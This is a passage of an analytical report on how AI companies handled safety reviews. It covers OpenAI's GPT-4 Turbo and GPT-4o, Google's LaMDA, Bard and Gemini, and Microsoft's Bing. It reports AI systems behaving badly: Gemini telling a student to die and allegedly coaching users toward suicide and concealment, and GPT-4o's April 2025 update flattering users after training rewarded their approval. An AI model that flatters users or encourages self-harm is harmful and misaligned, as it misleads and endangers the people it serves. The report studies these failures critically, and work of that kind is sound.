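The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is about whether OpenAI needed a review at all. The main evidence is the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The jury watched her video deposition on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that, according to Murati, Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board.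 She testified that his statement was false. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

Murati took part in the conversation she described, so her evidence is better than Kokotajlo's on India. But the lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth "as you understand it", and her answer cannot establish whether he knew he was wrong. Peters calls Altman's statement a lie, while Futurism's *Under Oath* more cautiously calls it incorrect.

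Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a broader claim, that Altman had not only misled colleagues about the need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo but also released the model without one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer, an expert witness whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo supplied, so his answer is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review. Murati's reported testimony does not show this either, because OpenAI could have carried out a review even if Altman had given a false reason for skipping it.

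### What the witnesses said in court

Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. His lawyers used the missed reviews as evidence that OpenAI had neglected its mission.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, gave the most useful testimony on India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the need "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". If a company skips the review of a fairly harmless model, its staff get used to treating reviews as optional, and a later model may be dangerous. Campbell also conceded under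 questioning that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. She is a more credible witness because this concession did not help the side that had called her.

Her judgement of the risk is reasonable if she had in mind dangers such as cyberattacks. It is less reassuring about how the assistant talks to users, because a model too weak to help an attacker can still tell a frustrated user that he is powerless and that nobody will believe him.

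McCauley and Helen Toner, another former director, testified by video about the decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Toner said that no single event had caused it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" in his honesty and candour and in his resistance to their oversight. McCauley said that they had real doubts about trusting what he told them. She also said that OpenAI's structure, in which a non-profit board oversaw a commercial company, worked only if the executives kept the board informed. Her conversation about India is an example of their failure to do so.

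In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati's complaints are that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth. These complaints do not weaken her account of the conversation about the safety board, but they are not a general warning about safety or evidence that OpenAI was releasing dangerous models.

OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. Altman testified on 12 May that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He told Molo that he considered himself completely trustworthy. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak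 from experience about India or GPT-4 Turbo.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the two- to three-year time limits for his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case ended on timing, the court made no finding on whether anyone had bypassed the safety board or lied about it.

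### Why the board could not stop the test

Microsoft could run the Indian test without the safety board's help, and the board had no technical means of preventing it. OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure computers, and Microsoft had received GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Because Microsoft also owned the search engine, its engineers could show the model's answers to users.

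The companies could have kept the model switched off for the public until the board issued an access key, so that an engineer who forgot or ignored the rule couldn't start the test. Instead, the board could examine only what the companies brought to it, and in Microsoft's description, nobody had a duty to report a release that had missed its review. An engineer could start the test and the board might never hear about it. On Kokotajlo's account, the board found out because Bing was behaving badly. If the bot had been polite, the missing review might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

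Approval after a test has started is also weaker than approval beforehand. Reviewers who are unsure before a test can ask for another week of work, but once it is running, they have to tell a partner to shut down something that its staff have built and its users already have. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers, so OpenAI had reason to avoid a confrontation over a small trial. It is unknown whether this affected the later approval.

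There is a reasonable case for letting small trials go ahead without a full review. Bing, like any search engine, constantly tests changes on a fraction of its users, and a joint panel could not examine each one without badly slowing the work. Scott's argument that developers have to experiment in public also applies here. But the companies could have agreed in advance to exempt small trials, provided that they limited the number of users and passed on complaints. That would have preserved the precedent Campbell cared about and given Gupta's complaint a way to reach the panel. Shaw did not claim that such an exemption existed.

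Even a board that could enforce its decisions might not have prevented the hostile persona's release in February 2023. Shaw did not withdraw his claim that reviewers had approved that launch when he made his second statement, and Microsoft's policy paper also lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the process. If he was right, the persona reached the public twice, first because Microsoft had not asked for a review and later after a review had taken place. Better procedure is less likely to fix the second failure, because the reviewers had to rely on the companies' own tests, and none of the measures Microsoft has described for Bing covered how the assistant treated its users.

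## Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

In 2020 Google announced a conversational model called Meena and decided not to let the public use it. In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google released a chatbot called Bard, although two of its reviewers had advised against it. The case is more directly relevant than most to how competition affects safety reviews, because the same company reviewed similar products before and after a rival's success. Much of the evidence comes from current and former staff, many of them unnamed, but reporters also reviewed internal messages, slides and a recording.

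### The models Google kept back

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project around 2018. He wanted it to imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier chatbot. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, some colleagues were uneasy about chatbots because of what had happened to Microsoft's Tay. Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The team asked to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its early text model GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the leaders had decided that it fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said that Meena had been through many reviews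 and that the company had held it back for various reasons over the years.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to open it to outside researchers and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. They later pressed for a public demonstration too. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. Instead, in May 2021, Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

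Google may have come close to a release a year later. The company dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer, in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered launching a version of it at its May 2022 conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. He had a stake in the story, and Google maintained that his concerns had no merit.

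Google also had business reasons for caution. People familiar with the company told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told Fortune (2023) that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". A chatbot that invents facts can mislead users and also make them trust Google less, so the early refusals do not show how much weight the company gave to safety alone.

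### Character.AI

Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but he would not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies that November. In 2022 the company released Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, such as Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer later said that he and De Freitas had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

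Google had told the Journal that it had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups about releasing AI. Its refusal to release LaMDA helped drive the people who knew the technology best to the startup Character.AI. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* lists two lawsuits that followed. In October 2024, a plaintiff accused Character.AI of being partly responsible for the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, alleging that a bot had posed as a real person, a therapist and a romantic partner. In a second suit, filed in Texas that December, the plaintiffs alleged serious harm to thousands of children. Character.AI's products were not copies of LaMDA, but the allegations concern the kind of open-ended, role-playing chatbot that Google had declined to release.

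### The fast track

After ChatGPT's success, Pichai declared a "code red". According to a slide presentation described in a January 2023 New York Times article, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The company set up a "Green Lane" to get faster approval of AI products from the staff who check whether technology is fair and ethical. It also planned to let development teams do their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

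In the slides, Google made accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation priorities for its planned search chatbot. For other products, it aimed to curb hateful, dangerous or false content without expecting to prevent it. Google had also compared its tools for recognising hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content with OpenAI's, using figures OpenAI had published, and its own did worse in every category. It was speeding up approval despite these results.

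Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, director of the Responsible Innovation group, which was charged with upholding the AI principles, described the meeting to her staff. In a recording, she paraphrased Walker as saying "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article.

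Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, reports that Gennai also said at a meeting in December 2022 that child safety still required 100 per cent. She said the usual target for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, was 99 per cent, but that 80 or 85 per cent might now be enough for a launch. Employees told Bloomberg that the leadership expected the public to forgive faults in new products as long as Google called them "experiments".

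### The dispute over Bard's review

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. That month an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Google asked staff to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar" and another found it "cringe-worthy". One tester reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

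In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Two people told the Times that the reviewers believed the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. The same people said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had made Bard a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

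It is impossible to tell whether Gennai softened the assessment without comparing the two versions of the document, but she did not deny removing the recommendation. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. By her account, then, calling Bard an experiment, which was meant to make the public more forgiving, also meant that reviewers had no say on the launch. If senior leaders saw only the edited document, they may have approved Bard without knowing that the reviewers wanted to stop it.

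The reviewers had little formal power. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud products. Gennai's team required reviews of research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children, but other projects could skip them. Safety staff said they had been told not to obstruct the generative AI tools in development.

Google opened Bard to its first users on 21 March through a site separate from its search engine. It also limited how much each person could interact with Bard, as Microsoft had done with Bing a month earlier (Fortune, 2023). An Associated Press reporter who tested Bard that week found it tamer than Bing and saw none of Bing's disturbing behaviour (Fortune, 2023). Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

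One reporter's conversation cannot rule out rare failures, but Bard had no public episode like Bing's. Google's staff had warned mostly about false and dangerous information, so Bard's calm persona does not prove them wrong. Gennai's team had separately recorded a concern that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. That concern became much more important with Bard's successor.

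### Gemini's hostile and self-abasing replies

Google renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024. That November, Gemini told a student using it for homework that he was a burden on society and should die. Google called the reply nonsensical and a violation of its policies, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* treats the message as proof that Google knew of the danger before later cases. The message was a warning that Gemini could abuse a user unprompted, but one such reply is poor evidence that Google could foresee months of delusional conversation.

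In 2025 users posted exchanges in which Gemini, after failing at a task such as fixing a program, repeatedly called itself a failure and a disgrace. A Google manager described this as a looping bug. That plausibly explains the repetition, because self-criticism earlier in a conversation makes more of it likely, much as arguments with Bing tended to continue. It does not explain why Gemini began to insult itself.

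Google did not say in either explanation whether it had tested for such behaviour. Common tests could easily miss both failures. A misuse test would not have covered the student's conversation, because he had asked only for help with his homework. A coding test checks whether the program works, so a model that fails gets the same score whether it apologises once or a hundred times.

### The lawsuits over Gemini

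On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who killed himself in October 2025. It appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. The Decoder, drawing on the complaint and transcripts seen by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jonathan had no documented history of mental illness and formed an intense relationship with Gemini over two months. The chatbot called him its husband and sent him on "missions" to obtain a robot body for it. O'Brien (2026) reports an allegation that one mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport.

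Gavalas once asked whether he was in a role-playing game so realistic that players doubted it was a game. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the complaint alleges that Gemini dismissed his doubt and treated the question as a symptom of dissociation. This would be a serious failure even if the conversation had begun as fiction, because his question gave the assistant a clear chance to step out of character. The complaint also alleges that the dangerous escalation came after he turned on Gemini Live, the voice mode, and switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a feature that responds to emotion in a user's voice.

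Google did not offer a cause. It said in a statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also said it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. The statement and the allegations could both be true. A test that counted hotline referrals would pass those replies even if Gemini went back to playing his wife in the next message. According to a summary on AI Law Wiki, the complaint also alleges that Gavalas's account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags and that Google never intervened. If so, Google's software detected a problem, and the failure was in how the company responded.

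A second family sued on 2 November 2026. Their daughter, whom the complaint calls Emma, was a 13-year-old in North Carolina with a school-issued Chromebook. The family alleges that Gemini persuaded her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She survived because the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written and her parents intervened. NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* reports that the school had blocked the Gemini app, but she could still reach the model through AI Mode in Google Search.

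EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, alleges that executives knew Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, was Google's most dangerous model yet and rushed it out to gain ground on competitors. The complaint cites tests by KORA, an independent research group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the model scored 33 per cent lower on safety than its predecessor in those tests and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately 7 per cent of the time.

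If those figures are right, Google could have found the decline by running the same conversations on the old and new models. The figures do not show that it did so, or that Pichai saw such a result before the release. Google's spokesperson said the company was reviewing the claims and had worked extensively with medical professionals and academic experts on features that help young people find support, according to CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop*. That week Google also said it would turn Gemini off by default for school accounts, though schools would still have to accept some AI features to keep Google Search. No court had ruled on the family's claims when Bot Mutiny published its summary on 6 November.

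### What the comparison can prove about competition

Competition clearly changed how Google reviewed its chatbots. The council's meeting, the Green Lane and the plan to recalibrate risk all came within weeks after ChatGPT's release. The slides and Gennai's recorded remarks are much stronger evidence than the timing alone, because they link the hurry to the company's new priorities.

It is harder to show that Google would have withheld Bard if ChatGPT had failed. Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, so Bard may have been a better candidate for release than Meena. Google had also been demonstrating chatbot-style search internally since early 2022 and, according to Lemoine, had already considered a public release that year.

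Nick Fox, a Google executive who helped create its search engine, told Smith (2026), in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that he had been surprised by how inaccurate ChatGPT was and by people's willingness to use it anyway. Once Google saw that users would tolerate mistakes, it had less reason to fear for its reputation, even if the danger to users was the same. Fox still thought that releasing earlier would have been wrong. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, took the opposite view, saying that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

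The proposal to lower the fairness pass mark from 99 per cent to 80 or 85 is the best evidence that Google's standard fell. Technical progress would not justify the change, because a better model can pass an unchanged test. Changed public expectations might, but Gennai cited the pace of releases. Her remarks do not establish what score Bard received, or that Google formally adopted the lower mark.

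The evidence also doesn't show that the hurried review of 2023 caused Gemini's later failures. The message to the student came 20 months after Bard's launch, and Google had replaced the underlying models and added features by the time of the conversations in the lawsuits. To separate the effects of competition from those of technical progress, an investigator would need Google's scores for Meena, LaMDA and Bard on the same tests, and the pass mark in force each time.

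## GPT-4o: the 2024 launch and the April 2025 update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks. Staff complained that the company was rushing the tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter its users, and it withdrew the update within days. Staff had doubts about this update too, because they thought something was wrong with the assistant's manner, which no launch test measured.

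Most of the evidence about the launch comes from unnamed employees. The update is better documented because OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem and the New York Times investigated it. The Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on accounts from more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

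### One week of tests in May 2024

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a preparedness team to test its models for catastrophic risks. The company defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big opportunity to use the team's new testing protocol.

In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The Post cited three people, whom it did not name because they feared retaliation. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

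A representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and had agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs so it could start testing as soon as the final model arrived, and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that receives the risk scores, that there would be little time to study them.

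The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI had something it could safely launch on the day, but it depended on reviewers spotting an alarming result in the few days they had. The preparedness representative recalled the team's verdict as "Let's not do it again." OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but would allow more time in future.

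Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One of their unnamed sources said the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she said the date could not move. The sources said OpenAI chose the date largely because of Google, which was due to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from them, so it scheduled its own event for the day before.

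OpenAI denied this and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. The timing of the two events fits the sources' account but cannot prove it. If the sources are right, OpenAI limited the time for a safety test because of a competitor's schedule, which is a more direct effect of competition than anyone has documented for Bing's launch.

The accounts also differ on whether OpenAI finished its safety tests before the launch. According to Kahn and colleagues, the company had not fully completed or verified them by then, although the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release. A researcher later told colleagues that the model might present a "high" risk of persuasion, meaning it was very effective at changing people's minds. Under OpenAI's rules, the company could not release a model with that rating until safeguards had lowered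 the risk. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the correct rating was "medium".

### What the 2024 tests measured

OpenAI published its test results in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. The card covers four categories of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or acquire resources. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in every category except persuasion. In hacking competitions, for example, the model solved 19 per cent of high-school-level tasks, none at college level and 1 per cent at professional level, with ten attempts at each task.

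Researchers tested whether GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the writers in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the medium band for persuasion.

None of these tests examined GPT-4o's persona. Persuasion testing came closest, since flattery is also a way to influence people, but it measured how well the model could argue for a political position, not how it would respond to someone who wanted praise for a bad decision. More time in May 2024 might have made the scores more reliable, but it would probably not have exposed a tendency to flatter. On 15 April 2025, ten days before completing the update, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it tested for before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).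 That decision is open to criticism for other reasons, but a test of political persuasion would probably not have caught the faulty update.

OpenAI's red-teaming was broader. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked with successive versions from early March to late June 2024. The first ten tried only single exchanges. Later groups held longer conversations, and in the last phase 65 people used the voice mode in the iPhone app. Much of this work took place after the May launch because it concerned the new voice mode, which most paying users did not get until September. The subjects OpenAI assigned included anthropomorphism, the habit of treating software as a person.

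According to the GPT-4o system card, people in early tests used language that might show they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that red-teamers with early access to the voice mode thanked it more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI thought the remarks seemed benign but called for further study.

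The testers' remarks are weak evidence, because people also say goodbye to cars and ships, and some of the testers may have been joking. But the testers had a professional reason to be sceptical and used the model only for a limited time, while a lonely customer could talk to it every night for a year.

In autumn 2024, OpenAI worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Using voice made no difference to their outcomes. The finding does not show that heavy use harmed people, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it gave OpenAI a reason not to assume that users who came back more often were better off.

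Some OpenAI employees had worried about this years earlier. In 2020 the company was supplying its technology to Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

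### A reward for being liked

By early 2025 OpenAI also knew that ChatGPT tended to flatter. In February, members of its Model Behavior team, which shapes the assistant's tone, told The Verge that they wanted to eliminate "empty praise" and make it less of a "people pleaser", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*. OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. In March, Sam Altman and other executives received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it.

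The April 2025 update combined several changes, which OpenAI says included better use of user feedback, better memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined with the others.

One change in the April 2025 update involved user feedback. ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, and OpenAI turned those clicks into an additional reward signal, so that training favoured the kinds of answer users had approved of. OpenAI has not published the method in detail.

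*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that developers usually turn people's preferences into a reward by fitting a function to labellers' comparisons of answers. The function scores each answer, and training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers without letting it move too far from a fixed earlier version. If labellers tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the function will give agreement a higher score, whether or not anyone at the company intended that.

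Suppose that a man sends ChatGPT the first chapter of his novel and asks whether he should leave his job to write full time. An honest answer praises his dialogue and advises him to keep the job until he has finished a draft. It scores 0.80 on the main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, but 0.50 on user approval, because many people in his position would be disappointed. A flattering answer calls him a major talent and urges him to resign this week. It scores 0.70 on the main reward and 0.90 on approval. (All the numbers are invented.)

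If approval has weight *w* and the main reward has the remaining weight, an answer's total is (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × approval. The result depends on *w*:

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on the second, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71. The two answers tie when the second reward's weight is 0.20.

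This also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. If two teams each make a change that gives approval a weight of 0.15, each team can test its own change and correctly report that the honest answer still wins. When the company combines the changes, approval has a weight of 0.30 and the flattering answer wins. The honest answer still gets the higher main reward in every row of the table, but that reward no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome. This matches OpenAI's explanation that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

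Even a lead of 0.05 can change an assistant's character, because training repeatedly favours the higher-scoring kind of answer. The effect also appears in a simpler technique, best-of-N, in which the software writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each draft has a 10 per cent chance of flattering the novelist and is otherwise honest, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts flatters him is about 81 per cent, and under the last row's weights the software will keep a flattering one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead, but that also shifts a model towards the answers that score best.

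OpenAI may already have been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in some other way when the April update added a reward signal based on it. The company's first, shorter explanation described learning from this feedback as a normal part of shaping a model's behaviour. Several commentators may therefore have read too much into the later post-mortem when they took it to mean that OpenAI had never before used the data as a reward. One of them, Simon Willison, an independent developer who praised the candour of OpenAI's account, was surprised because the company had been collecting the clicks for years.

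People who had worked at OpenAI also criticized the use of this data. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users, whereas one trained to score well on mathematics might cheat by producing answers that only look correct.

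OpenAI defended the signal on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is fair, since a person who gets a broken spreadsheet formula is well placed to report it. Keeping the thumbs-down and discarding the thumbs-up, as Lowe's objection suggests, would not solve the problem, because the novelist could give a thumbs-down to the advice to keep his job, and training would then still discourage honesty. Ratings are better evidence when users can check an answer than when they are asking to be judged.

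OpenAI staff mentioned other causes. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update first went out with a system message that had unintended effects. The company also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but did not find that it did so in general. Both could have added to the training's effect. OpenAI hasn't published tests isolating each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

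### The decision to release HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, four employees said.

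HH then went to the Model Behavior team for its vibe check. A team member told the Times that HH felt off and was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH.

In its post-mortem on the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that the offline evaluations, especially those of behaviour, generally looked good, and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that it was "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users was not yet part of the release process. It therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive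 signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ most on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times's sources described a team that had identified the problem, named it and set up a place to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place on Slack and never reached the formal test results. OpenAI did acknowledge that it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The difference matters because OpenAI needed a better test if the testers expressed only vague unease, but if they said that the model flattered people, it already had the information it needed and overruled them.

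The staff account is more persuasive on this point, because three employees described the Slack channel and "over-the-top" validation is close to a definition of sycophancy. OpenAI also had an interest in making the warning seem faint. But the employees spoke months after the failure became public, and may have remembered their warning as clearer than it was. The messages would show how clear it was, but OpenAI has not released them.

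Only the Times names the versions and reports that the daily return rate was important. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT and was overseeing the update, told the paper that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some staff found this controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's statement that its A/B tests recorded "usage patterns" supports this, but the company does not say that those patterns helped HH win. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company looks at whether people return because it shows ChatGPT is useful.

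People may return to an assistant because it is useful or because it always takes their side, and the return rate doesn't show which reason brought them back. The thumbs ratings in the A/B test had a further weakness, because OpenAI had trained the update to earn users' approval and then took their approval as evidence that the training had worked. If flattery had distorted the reward signal, it was likely to distort the test results too.

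A direct test for sycophancy would have been independent of both and not hard to obtain. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. A tester could also build one from OpenAI's own Model Spec, which requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. The tester would ask each question neutrally, ask it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was going against its goals.

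Such a test might still have missed some of HH's worst replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. This definition suits questions with a correct answer, but a user who says "I'm quitting my job to write a novel" is describing a plan, so the assistant has no fact to get wrong. To catch flattery in replies to such messages, testers also need to judge how much encouragement the plan deserves, the kind of judgement the Model Behavior team had supplied.

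Neither account identifies who made the final decision, and Georgetown Law still listed that question as unanswered at the end of July 2025. There is also no sign that a competitor's launch determined the date, as staff alleged it had in May 2024. Competition may have had an indirect effect by making daily use such an important measure. But that is an inference from OpenAI's commercial position, and the company had other reasons to want more people to use ChatGPT.

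### The rollback, day by day

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In its release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

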